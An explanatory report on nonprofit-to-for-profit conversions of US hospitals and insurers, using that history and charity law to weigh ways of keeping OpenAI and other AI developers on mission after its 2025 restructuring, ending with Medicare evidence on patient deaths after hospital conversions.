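# Lessons from nonprofit-to-for-profit conversions for keeping AI developers on mission

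## What a nonprofit conversion is and how AI developers came to it

A nonprofit conversion is any transaction that turns a business run by a nonprofit into one run for its owners' profit. Several hundred American hospitals, health insurers and health plans have converted since the early 1980s, and economists, regulators and courts have recorded what became of their money and their patients. The subject became relevant to artificial intelligence through OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which started as a charity in 2015 and in October 2025 completed a restructuring that gave its investors ordinary shares in a for-profit company. Hospitals and AI developers face much the same difficulty when they convert. Each has a mission, the purpose written into its founding documents, which it has a legal duty to pursue as a nonprofit. After the conversion it also has owners who expect a return.

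### What a nonprofit is and what it owns

A nonprofit may charge for its services, pay its staff well and end the year with a surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it. Lawyers and economists call this rule the nondistribution constraint, and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used it in 1980 to explain why nonprofits exist. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) still describes his account as the leading economic theory. Hansmann started from what he called contract failure, in which buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. The relatives of a nursing-home resident, for example, often cannot judge the care, and an owner who keeps the profit can gain by skimping where nobody will notice. Managers who cannot keep the savings have less reason to skimp, so the nonprofit form gives customers and donors some assurance. If Hansmann is right,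 a conversion weakens that assurance where people need it most, in the aspects of a service that buyers and regulators cannot easily measure or write into a contract (hard-to-observe quality).

The constraint would mean little if directors could raise money as a charity and later keep the assets. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, forbids this. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, a charity's assets belong irrevocably to charitable purposes. Directors may dissolve a charity, but whatever remains must go to another nonprofit with the same or a similar purpose. Besides buildings and cash, charitable assets include things such as a hospital's trademarks and patient lists, as well as any shares a charity owns in a company and any rights it has to control one.

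Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, concludes in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that, strictly speaking, a charity cannot convert to a for-profit and can only sell its assets. The buyer uses the assets in a for-profit business, and the proceeds of the sale take on the assets' charitable status. Jones regards taxpayers as the real owners of the assets, and directors as stewards, because taxpayers subsidised the assets through tax exemptions and deductions for donors.

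On this reasoning, the law protects the value of a charity's assets better than it protects the charity's original activity. A charity that sells its assets at fair market value, the price an informed and independent buyer and seller would agree on, is as rich after the sale as before. But if its purpose was to treat the sick of one town, it now has a fund instead of a hospital, and whether the fund can do the hospital's charitable work is an open question.

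### The forms a conversion takes and the legal steps

Consumers Union, the advocacy group now known as Consumer Reports, campaigned on health-care conversions and drafted a model law to govern them. Its *Conversions 101* defines a conversion broadly, because a company can gain control of a charity's business without buying it outright. The definition covers sales, leases, mergers, joint ventures and other deals that transfer control of at least 10 per cent of a nonprofit's assets or operations, or of $5 million, whichever is less.

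Hospitals usually converted through acquisition. When the chain Hospital Corporation of America bought Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, in 1985, the proceeds funded two conversion foundations, which are charities that make grants with the money from a conversion. HealthOne in Denver instead entered a joint venture with the chain Columbia/HCA in 1995, and the nonprofit side then concentrated on training doctors. Joint ventures worried regulators more than sales did. The for-profit partner usually became the managing partner and ran the hospital, and some early deals gave the community no assurance that it would ever recover the value of its assets. Insurers tended to restructure. The same organisation, often under the same executives, changed from a nonprofit to a corporate form and later issued shares or merged.

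The first legal step is to notify the attorney general, the state official who supervises charities and can sue on behalf of the public they serve. A California charity must give 20 days' notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California* reproduces the statute, which exempts transactions in the usual course of the charity's activities. Notice is a weak requirement because the attorney general must object or go to court to stop the deal. The rule is stricter for a charity that wants to become a business corporation or merge with one. It needs the attorney general's written consent in advance and must certify that all its charitable assets will go to another charity.

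Hospital deals get the closest scrutiny. The attorney general holds at least one public meeting and, if the deal involves a general hospital with 50 or more beds, commissions an expert study of how it would affect local care. The attorney general can approve the deal, reject it, or approve it with conditions, which are promises about future conduct, such as keeping an emergency room open or maintaining the existing level of charity care.

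The next step is to value the assets, which creates a conflict of interest if the people selling them are also buying them. The California Department of Justice gives the example of a charity whose directors vote to turn its school into a business. Officials would ask whether the stated value of the assets is the true market value, whether the directors will become shareholders of the new company, whether the terms of payment are fair, and whether the charity receiving the proceeds has a similar purpose. In complex cases they usually want an independent appraisal. Jones adds that directors with a stake in the buyer must leave the negotiation to others who have none, and that federal tax law can impose heavy excise taxes on those who get this wrong. Directors can also breach their duties through a bad process even when the price is good. Delaware's Supreme Court found that they had done so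 in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a case about an ordinary company whose shareholders received more than the market price.

If a charity's purpose itself has to change, the cy pres rule lets a judge redirect its property to a new purpose as near as possible to the old one. The classic American example is *Jackson v. Phillips*, decided in Massachusetts in 1867. Francis Jackson had left money to turn public opinion against slavery, which the Thirteenth Amendment then abolished. Some of his relatives asked for the money, but the court gave it to the education and support of freed slaves. The Uniform Trust Code, which many states have adopted, requires that the original purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The code deals with trusts, and states differ in how strictly they apply the rule to charities organised as corporations. Still, the wish to raise more money is hard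 to fit into any of those four categories, and organisations that want to convert generally argue that their purpose will stay the same.

### The waves in health care

Health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide or arrange medical care for a fixed fee, converted first. In the 1970s the dominant HMOs were nonprofits, and the federal government supported them with grants and loans. President Reagan ended that support in 1981. Plans that wanted to expand sought money from the stock market, and MaxiCare, FHP and PacifiCare were among those that converted in the following years. By early 1996 for-profit plans made up 72.8 per cent of all HMOs, according to a talk by the attorney Phillip Isenberg summarised in *Structuring Health Insurance Markets*. That share overstates the effect of conversions, because it also counts plans that commercial insurers and start-ups had founded as for-profits.

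Hospitals followed in larger numbers. By one careful count, 270 nonprofit hospitals converted between 1980 and 1995, 63 of them in the last two years, when Columbia/HCA was buying quickly. About one in ten of the converted hospitals later converted back.

The third wave, among the Blue Cross insurers, has the most to do with charity law. These insurers began in Dallas in 1929, when Baylor University's hospital offered schoolteachers 21 days of hospital care for $6 a year. According to Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield*, about half the states had passed laws for such plans by the end of the 1930s, and many of those laws declared the plans charitable. Most plans charged everyone in a community the same rate, until commercial insurers began winning healthier groups with lower prices.

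Blue Cross of California was the first to attract national attention, when it tried to move its assets into a for-profit subsidiary without setting their value aside for the public. In 1994, at the plan's request, the national association that licenses the Blue Cross name stopped requiring its members to be nonprofits. Beaulieu (2004) counted fourteen plans that had since become for-profit. Some of them denied that they had ever been charities. Consumer Reports, which was a party to these fights, disputed that claim at length. The plans had an obvious motive for making it, since an insurer that was never a charity would owe the public nothing when it converted.

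### Why organisations converted

Hospitals that changed ownership did so mostly because they needed money. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002) describes sixteen that changed ownership between 1993 and 1996, not all of them from nonprofit to for-profit. All but one reported financial stress or expected it soon. Nearly all said they could not compete for contracts with managed-care insurers, which send their members to selected hospitals, and hoped a larger partner would give them more bargaining power. Those converting from nonprofit to for-profit also wanted to raise money by selling shares, which a nonprofit cannot do because it cannot promise investors a share of its profits. Hospitals rarely changed ownership in order to change their mission. If missions suffered, it was therefore seldom intentional, and asking directors about their intentions would have been a poor safeguard.

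In the 1990s, chains paid around eight times a nonprofit hospital's annual earnings, while investors valued the chains at 20 to 21 times theirs. A hospital earning $10 million a year would have cost about $80 million and added about $200 million to the chain's value, if investors valued its earnings like the rest of the chain's. A chain could therefore be tempted to buy a hospital even if it had no plan to run it better.

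People disagree about how badly nonprofits needed shareholders' money. The head of Blue Cross of California cited limited access to capital markets as a reason to convert. The American Prospect questioned such arguments, pointing out that nonprofits had in recent decades financed themselves from retained earnings and debt. Selling equity also changes an organisation, because shareholders who paid for growth continue to expect it.

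### OpenAI's route

OpenAI also needed capital, although it was not in financial distress. Investors valued it at $157 billion in October 2024. Its founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its stated purpose at the time was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology (Beaty, 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*). Its tax filings have described the goal as AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

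That last phrase no longer fit well after 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to bring in investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This "capped-profit" structure had its most public test in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

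By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI was considering a new structure, and lawyers began to ask what the nonprofit would have to be paid for. Beaty lists intellectual property, patents, commercial products, licences, and control of the subsidiaries, which is probably the hardest to price. OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. (California uses the same name for its ordinary charities.) The nonprofit would receive shares and give up control. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by a coalition of critics, this would have left a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

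In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI reversed the central part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It still planned to remove the caps on investors' returns. "This is not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler," Altman wrote. The company had told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit structure. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubted that a cap of a hundred times the investment could have hindered fundraising.

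The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new PBC, OpenAI Group, and received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, an early investor, got 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation and concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of its discussions with the two states. By the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By comparison,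 the roughly 135,000 charities registered in California in 2017, a count that leaves out many hospitals and universities, reported about $900 billion in total. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI's restructuring was a conversion in the broad sense that health-care regulators came to need. Other shareholders own nearly three-quarters of a business that a charity once ran, and their returns are no longer capped. Some would hesitate to call it a conversion because a charity still appoints the company's board, and Altman was right that it was not a sale. A typical hospital sale left the charity with cash and no say over the hospital, whereas the OpenAI Foundation kept its say and has most of its wealth in shares of the company it is supposed to restrain.

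Two other developers became benefit corporations without first being charities. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. It is a PBC in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect directors. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started out as a Nevada benefit corporation. Neither company began with charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, so much of the law that gave two states leverage over OpenAI does not apply to them.

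## Four views of how to keep a converted organisation on mission

People who debated OpenAI's restructuring, and hospital conversions before it, disagreed about how to keep a converted organisation on mission. The sale view is that a charity should sell the business at a fair price and use the money to pursue the mission. The control view is that the charity should keep control of the business whatever price it is offered. The conditions view is that the business should be allowed to convert if it makes binding promises. The regulation view is that rules should cover what companies do and leave their corporate form alone. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. OpenAI argued for something close to the sale view in December 2024, but by May 2025 it had dropped the idea that the charity should give up control.

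### Sell at a fair price

OpenAI made the case for giving up charitable control in its December 2024 plan. Its lawyers repeated the part about capital in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Both documents concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. The argument runs roughly as follows:

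1. To influence how AGI turns out, OpenAI has to build the most advanced AI itself.
2. That takes far more capital than donors will give, and investors on this scale want ordinary shares.
3. The charity can swap its interest in the business for shares at a fair valuation, so it gives up control without losing wealth.
4. A rich charity with its own staff can do more for humanity than one whose main job is to oversee a company.

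The evidence that OpenAI needed more capital is good. It collected about $137 million in cash donations. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and by late 2024 it was citing the hundreds of billions that large companies were investing. Its lawyers told California that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from two years earlier, and that Google had committed $75 billion to AI. Investors also had leverage. According to Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at the UCLA School of Law, OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025 on terms that could oblige it to return $20 billion if it had not restructured by the end of the year.

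The plan gave much less detail on what the charity would do with its wealth. OpenAI promised initiatives "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". A fund of that kind could do plenty of good, but it is hard to see how it would ensure anything about AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported a further worry from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy. He thought a well-funded nonprofit on the side might give the company too much leeway to become a "normal company", even though the mission depends on the company's own decisions on matters such as pricing and safety measures.

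In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz doubted that the law allowed OpenAI's charity to change its purpose at all. But they also set out terms on which the charity could stop being the parent company and still do roughly its old job. It would have to receive fair market value, including compensation for losing control and a share of the enormous value OpenAI expects to create, with enough of it in liquid assets to operate. More than half of its directors would need to have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its work would have to include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

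A foundation like that would be free to support another developer, which a parent company can hardly do. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), Chan Loui imagined it deciding that Anthropic was doing a great job and giving Anthropic its resources. Bethany McLean, one of the interviewers, added that other developers would carry on if OpenAI shut down, so whoever controls OpenAI may no longer control very much. This is probably the best argument for selling, because a charity gives up less by selling its control of one developer when there are many others. OpenAI made a similar point about its caps on investors' returns, which it thought had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate.

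Even so, the need for capital does not make a sale necessary. Investors objected to OpenAI's unfamiliar shares with capped returns, and in October 2025 OpenAI replaced those shares while leaving the charity in charge. OpenAI is only one company, and its investors were unusually eager, but its experience suggests that raising capital on this scale requires ordinary shares and does not require the charity to leave.

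### Keep the charity in control

In an open letter in April, Not for Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's original plan. The signatories included law professors, former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates. Together with what Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote about nonprofit law, the letter gives this argument:

1. A charity has to use its assets for its own stated purpose, and other good works are no substitute.
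2. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one means to that end, and building it first is no part of it.
3. The charity pursues this purpose mainly by controlling how a leading developer builds and releases its systems.
4. Once the charity has sold that control, no amount of money will buy it equal influence.
5. Selling control therefore abandons the purpose at any price.

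The letter describes a hypothetical nonprofit whose mission is the safe development of nuclear technology. In 1943 it sells its control of the Manhattan Project to a company and spends the proceeds on other charitable work. It has clearly given up its mission, even if it got an excellent price.

OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, supports the claim that building AGI first is not part of the company's purpose. OpenAI promises in the Charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A company whose purpose was to build AGI first would not promise that. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it.

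Chan Loui says OpenAI might argue that the restructuring changes the charity's activities but not its purpose, because the charity will still use its share of the profits to benefit humanity. She finds this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but OpenAI's nonprofit had a specific one, and its primary activity was to oversee the development of AGI. OpenAI could also ask a court to change the purpose under the cy pres rule, on the ground that the original purpose had become impracticable without more capital. She replies that the nonprofit could still pursue AGI at a slower and more thoughtful pace, which many would say was the reason for having a nonprofit.

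On capital, the letter's signatories replied that the directors could already consider investors' interests when that served the mission, so the plan would only have freed them to do so at the mission's expense. They also argued that OpenAI's legal duty to put humanity first was the main thing that set it apart from its competitors. The plan would have removed that duty, which would undercut any argument that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. The signatories held OpenAI to a higher standard because it had promised one and had benefited from the promise, but they did not claim that no commercial company could build AGI responsibly.

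Luigi Zingales, who also signed the letter, made a sharper argument to Chan Loui in the Chicago Booth Review interview. He argued that a charity's control costs investors money only when it stops the company from doing something profitable but bad for humanity. The public wants the charity to have control in exactly those cases, so investors who insist on removing it reveal that they want the company to be free to do such things. This argument is slightly too simple, because investors may also fear a board that misjudges what is good for humanity or acts without warning, and after November 2023 they had some reason to.

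That episode is also awkward for the control view because the nonprofit's board had full legal control of OpenAI when it dismissed Sam Altman, yet it had to take him back after most of the employees threatened to leave. McLean concluded that the board was toothless. Directors also risk little if they neglect the mission. Chan Loui thought an attorney general could remove them and perhaps impose penalties, but she agreed that insurance would probably cover the cost unless they had been grossly negligent. The letter concedes that the old safeguards did not stop management from trying to remove them, and it asks for a board with its own staff, budget and information.

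Control also comes in stronger and weaker forms. In a second letter in May, after OpenAI had promised to keep the nonprofit in charge, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained why the promise might not mean much. Under the old structure, the nonprofit owned the entity that managed the business, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. A controlling shareholder in an ordinary Delaware corporation can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions, but the directors run the company. In a PBC, the directors' default duty is to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, whoever elected them. If the charity dismissed directors for favouring profit, their successors would face the same circumstances and duty, and might have to make the same choice. The coalition therefore asked the two attorneys general to make OpenAI write the mission's priority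 into the new company's certificate of incorporation, and to back it with either strong powers for the nonprofit or some other independent enforcer.

### Why owners cut quality that nobody can measure

The control view assumes that people with shareholders to pay will behave differently from people without them. Oliver Hart, one of the Nobel laureates who signed the April letter, helped develop the standard theory of why they might. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service such as a prison with its own employees and when it should pay a private owner to run it.

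Their argument starts from the gaps in contracts. The government can write down the basic service and the price, but it cannot foresee every situation, and whoever owns the facility decides what happens in those the contract leaves out. The manager can put effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* and lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving quality produces a gain of *β(i)*, after the cost of the improvement. Neither kind of effort breaches the contract, and a court could not verify either.

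The best amount of cost-cutting for society maximises *c(e) − b(e) − e*. The manager should stop where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, when one more dollar of effort yields exactly one dollar of savings net of the harm. A private owner needs nobody's permission, keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm, and so continues until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too far whenever cuts do any harm. A public employee needs the government's approval for a cut. The model assumes that the two then bargain and share the gain net of the harm. The employee therefore takes the harm into account but receives at most half of the benefit, and so puts too little effort into everything.

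Suppose a hospital's manager can replace experienced night nurses with cheaper staff, because the contract requires adequate nursing without defining it. The change saves $100,000, does $80,000 of harm to patients, and takes effort the manager values at $30,000. Society ends up $10,000 worse off. A private owner gains $70,000 after effort and makes the change. A public employee would get $10,000, half of the saving minus the harm to patients, for $30,000 of effort, and so keeps the experienced nurses. The table compares this with a second cut, such as a cheaper laundry contract, that does patients only $10,000 of harm.

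| Thousands of dollars | Cheaper night staff | Cheaper laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | 100 | 100 |
| Harm to patients | 80 | 10 |
| Manager's effort | 30 | 30 |
| Net result for society | −10 | +60 |
| Private owner's gain | +70 | +70 |
| Public employee's gain | −20 | +15 |
| Nonprofit manager's gain, if each dollar saved is worth 25 cents to the manager | −5 | −5 |

The private owner gains the same amount in both columns, so an owner who looks only at profit has no reason to distinguish between the two cuts. The laundry column shows the drawback of weak incentives. The public employee makes that cut in this example, but if the government could carry out half of the idea without the employee, the employee's share would fall to $22,500 and the employee would not make the cut.

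The last row goes beyond the 1997 model, which compares only private owners with governments. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) connect the model to nonprofits in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, where they argue that founders choose nonprofit status to commit themselves to soft incentives. *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, by Warren, explains that people who cannot take profits home have to do something less valuable with them, so they give up less of everything else to get them. The nonprofit manager in the example, who values a dollar of profit at 25 cents, makes neither cut, which protects the patients but wastes money on laundry.

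The theory therefore makes a weaker case against private owners than supporters of the control view might want. In the model, private owners always have lower costs, but quality can be higher or lower, because an owner also has at least as strong a reason as an employee to improve the service. Hart and colleagues favoured private firms for collecting garbage, where cuts do little damage, and public employees for prisons, where the harm may be about as large as the saving and there is little room for innovation. They left health care open. The gains from innovation there are enormous, they wrote, but so is the damage from cost-cutting, and patients often cannot tell when a hospital has cut quality. AI development probably resembles health care in both respects. It may also violate the model's assumption that a cut never does more harm than it saves. Anyone who thinks a hurried safety test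 could end in catastrophe will reject that assumption for AI, and will then have a stronger case against leaving the decision to a profit-seeking owner.

### Convert under binding conditions

The two attorneys general who reviewed OpenAI's plan, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, let it proceed, but only with changes. Jennings's review took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the new company and be treated fairly in the deal, according to State AG Report. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta signed, also describes a restructuring in which the nonprofit retains control. Bonta then told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

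Neither of them has set out the reasoning as a general theory. Judging by what they agreed to, it is something like this:

1. The company needs capital, and investors will supply it more readily if the directors may consider their returns in most business decisions.
2. Profit and mission conflict most dangerously over a limited set of decisions, chiefly those about safety and security.
3. An attorney general who might go to court to stop a conversion can obtain promises about those decisions that no general law would impose.
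4. The attorney general can then monitor the company and sue if it breaks its promises.

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the state's agreement with OpenAI for leaving a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the changes had left both OpenAI and the public better off.

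The critics' verdict is more informative because they had wanted a different outcome. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts twenty concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the mission. The coalition thought the most important change from that plan was the nonprofit's right to approve decisions on safety and security. In those decisions, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The coalition also granted that the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely than before. They could always investigate the nonprofit's decisions, but OpenAI must now meet with them regularly and comply with specific terms.

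Hart and colleagues' theory suggests that a scheme like this is likely to fail where contracts fail, because a condition is a kind of contract. The regulator must foresee the situation, describe it, and later be able to show that the company broke its word. Their paper gives the example of ESMOR, a private company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the federal immigration service. An official report found that ESMOR had breached its contract in some instances and had told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials who worked on the premises. The immigration service had not done all it could to enforce the contract. The company's incentive to cut costs was much stronger than the officials' incentive to stop it.

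The same paper argues that control, unlike a promise, allows action before a clear breach. Hart and colleagues consider what would happen if a government handed its nuclear weapons to a private company under contract. A government that suspects one of its own generals of treason can dismiss the general at once, but with a contractor it would have to wait until a breach was clear, and by then it might be too late. Jennings and Bonta seem to have recognised this problem, because some of their conditions preserve control instead of prescribing conduct. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. How well the conditions work may therefore depend on whether the Foundation's directors are willing to use these powers, a weakness the control view shares.

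### Regulate conduct, whatever the form of ownership

The regulation view starts from hospitals. After reviewing the research on hospital ownership, Sloan asked whether there might be "more direct and efficient policy instruments" for getting good behaviour than blocking a type of conversion. His paper supplies the following argument:

1. Private hospitals behave much alike, whether they are nonprofit or for-profit.
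2. Some of the differences between them have other causes, such as where they choose to locate.
3. Blocking a conversion therefore does little about bad conduct, and it may leave a town with a failing hospital or none.
4. A rule against the conduct itself applies to every hospital, whoever owns it.

Sloan's example is false billing. If hospitals misreport their patients' conditions to get higher payments, the government can inspect the bills and punish the offenders. Trying to reduce the number of for-profit hospitals, in the hope that nonprofits will cheat less, is less direct and may not work. Some researchers have found that when a for-profit hospital adopts an aggressive practice, its nonprofit competitors may copy it. The point about location comes from a 1994 study by Norton and Staiger, who traced differences in behaviour between for-profit and other hospitals to where they had set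 up. A hospital built in a prosperous suburb will see few uninsured patients even if it turns no one away.

The argument has some force for AI that it lacks for hospitals. Google and Meta have no charitable parent, so nothing an attorney general obtains from OpenAI under charity law will bind them. OpenAI's founders started it because they feared Google would build AGI first. A safeguard that covers only OpenAI doesn't address that fear, while a rule on testing or release could cover every developer. If competition makes developers imitate one another, as it seems to do with hospitals, a single well-governed company would also struggle to stay different for long.

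Sloan was more cautious than the argument might suggest. His data showed more cases of pneumonia as a complication after hospitals became for-profit, and he concluded that officials should examine conversions case by case. He also gave terms in the contracts of sale much of the credit for hospitals' unchanged missions, a position close to the conditions view.

Rules on conduct also share a weakness with conditions. Hart and colleagues remark that any regulatory policy is an incomplete contract, so a regulator who cannot observe quality is no better placed than a buyer who cannot. A billing rule works because bills leave records, but it is much less clear what record would show that a developer had put less than full effort into looking for dangerous behaviour in a model.

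Owners can also influence the rules. Not for Private Gain's April letter accuses OpenAI of supporting AI regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and the coalition later regretted that the duty to put the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying. If for-profit owners lobby harder against regulation than charities would, ownership matters even to people who would rather rely on rules. Rules also have to exist before anyone can rely on them, and in April 2025 Chan Loui did not think the United States had an adequate regulatory framework for AGI.

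### The factual questions in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about law or values, such as whether a charity may ever trade its purpose for a richer one. A good deal of it concerns facts:

1. **Does conduct change after a conversion?** The control view predicts that it does, above all in quality that is hard to observe. The regulation view predicts that it mostly does not. Studies that follow the same organisation before and after it converts can test this, though only for outcomes that somebody recorded.
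2. **Does the charity get a fair price?** The sale view fails without one. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that OpenAI could not represent both the nonprofit and the for-profit in the same negotiation. Not for Private Gain objected that the original plan swapped one financial interest for another and put no dollar value on control.
3. **Does the money serve the mission?** A foundation can receive full value and spend it on something else, or on projects that suit the company whose shares it holds.
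4. **Do promises and control rights last?** The conditions view needs regulators who keep paying attention after the deal has closed. The control view needs directors who will use their powers against a company that has made their own charity rich. Both need terms that the company cannot later dilute.
5. **Is health care a fair guide to AI?** Nearly all the evidence on the other four questions comes from hospitals and insurers. A group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders cited the health-care conversions of the 1990s in its petition to Bonta, and OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison. They said that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting, and that the earlier cases relied on statutes written for health facilities. The point about statutes concerns an attorney general's powers and has no bearing on how managers behave once they have shareholders. The other objection is harder to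 dismiss, because a charity that sold its hospital to a chain did not go on appointing the hospital's board.

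## What happened to patients when hospitals became for-profit

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether an organisation's conduct changes after a conversion. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, kept records of what happened to patients at hospitals that converted. Researchers who have used these and similar records mostly agree that hospitals became more profitable and cut staff after converting, but they disagree about whether more patients died.

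### Why researchers study conversions

Comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals give mixed results. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 71 per cent of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, compared with 54 per cent at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that a slightly smaller share of heart-attack patients died in for-profit hospitals (6.26 per cent) than in nonprofits (6.53 per cent), but the survivors were more likely to be back in hospital within 30 days.

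Neither comparison isolates the effect of ownership, because the hospitals differ in other ways. For example, nonprofits are more often large teaching hospitals. Location also matters. Sloan describes a study by Mark McClellan and Douglas Staiger in which accounting for differences between counties shrank the gap in deaths between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals by about half.

Because a conversion changes a hospital's owner but not its location, researchers can compare the same hospital before and after, then subtract the change over the same years at similar hospitals that did not convert. Economists call this difference-in-differences. If death rates fell by one percentage point at converted hospitals and by two points at the others, researchers would count the one-point difference as harm, even though the converted hospitals had improved. Conversions are also the cases officials have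 to decide, since very few states bar for-profit companies from opening hospitals.

The method assumes that the converted hospitals would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest. This is doubtful because most hospitals that converted were short of money, and some may have been getting worse for years. A researcher who overlooks that decline will blame the new owner for it. Some hospitals would have closed if they hadn't converted, so patients could fare worse after a conversion than before it, but still better than if the hospital had closed.

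The bias can also make conversions look more harmful than they were. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that for-profit buyers tended to acquire hospitals with lower death rates than others in the same area. If some of those hospitals had just been lucky, their death rates would have risen again under any owner. A hospital can also get into financial trouble because its care is good, if it employs many nurses and buys expensive materials.

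Death rates may also change after a conversion because the new owner attracts sicker or healthier patients, or because the change of management disrupts the hospital for a while. Conversions from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership help test whether disruption is the cause. If it is, deaths should rise after those conversions too.

### Deaths after conversions in the 1980s and 1990s

The most worrying results come from Picone and colleagues. They linked a national survey of older Americans to Medicare records, which gave them 73,503 admissions to 3,645 hospitals between 1984 and 1995. Of these hospitals, 133 converted from government or nonprofit to for-profit ownership, and 81 converted in the opposite direction. The survey asked people whether they could do things such as bathe, walk across a room and balance a chequebook, so the researchers could adjust for how frail patients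 were before they fell ill, as well as for their diagnoses.

The researchers counted deaths within 30 days, six months and one year of admission. The longer periods mattered because the researchers expected for-profit owners to cut quality where it is hardest to observe. People can easily connect a death on the ward with the hospital, but they are much less likely to trace a death eight months later to a test the hospital never ran or a heart drug it never prescribed at discharge.

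The unadjusted share of patients who died within a year of admission was 24.8 per cent at hospitals five or more years before they became for-profit, 38.7 per cent in the first two years after conversion, and 33.2 per cent from the third year on. After adjusting for patients' health, national trends and differences between hospitals, the rise in the first two years was about 9 percentage points. If conversion made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate that large less than one time in 20. From the third year on, the adjusted death rate was almost exactly the same as it had been five or more years before conversion. Deaths within 30 days and within six months also rose in the first two years, by 3 and 5 points, but chance could explain those increases.

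Picone and colleagues found no comparable rise in deaths in the years before a conversion, which counts against the idea that these hospitals were already failing their patients. It is less certain whether the harm was temporary. When the researchers adjusted for the local area instead of the individual hospital, one-year deaths were 12 points higher in the first two years and still 5 points higher after that, and both increases were unlikely to be due to chance. They generally preferred the adjustment for individual hospitals.

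Staffing followed a similar path, reaching its lowest point one to two years after conversion and then recovering slightly. In the year of conversion, total wages fell much faster than the number of employees, which suggests that hospitals lost their more skilled staff. Operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs, ended up 6 percentage points higher than five or more years before conversion. Medicare did not pay more per stay, so the extra profit did not come from higher government payments, at least for Medicare patients.

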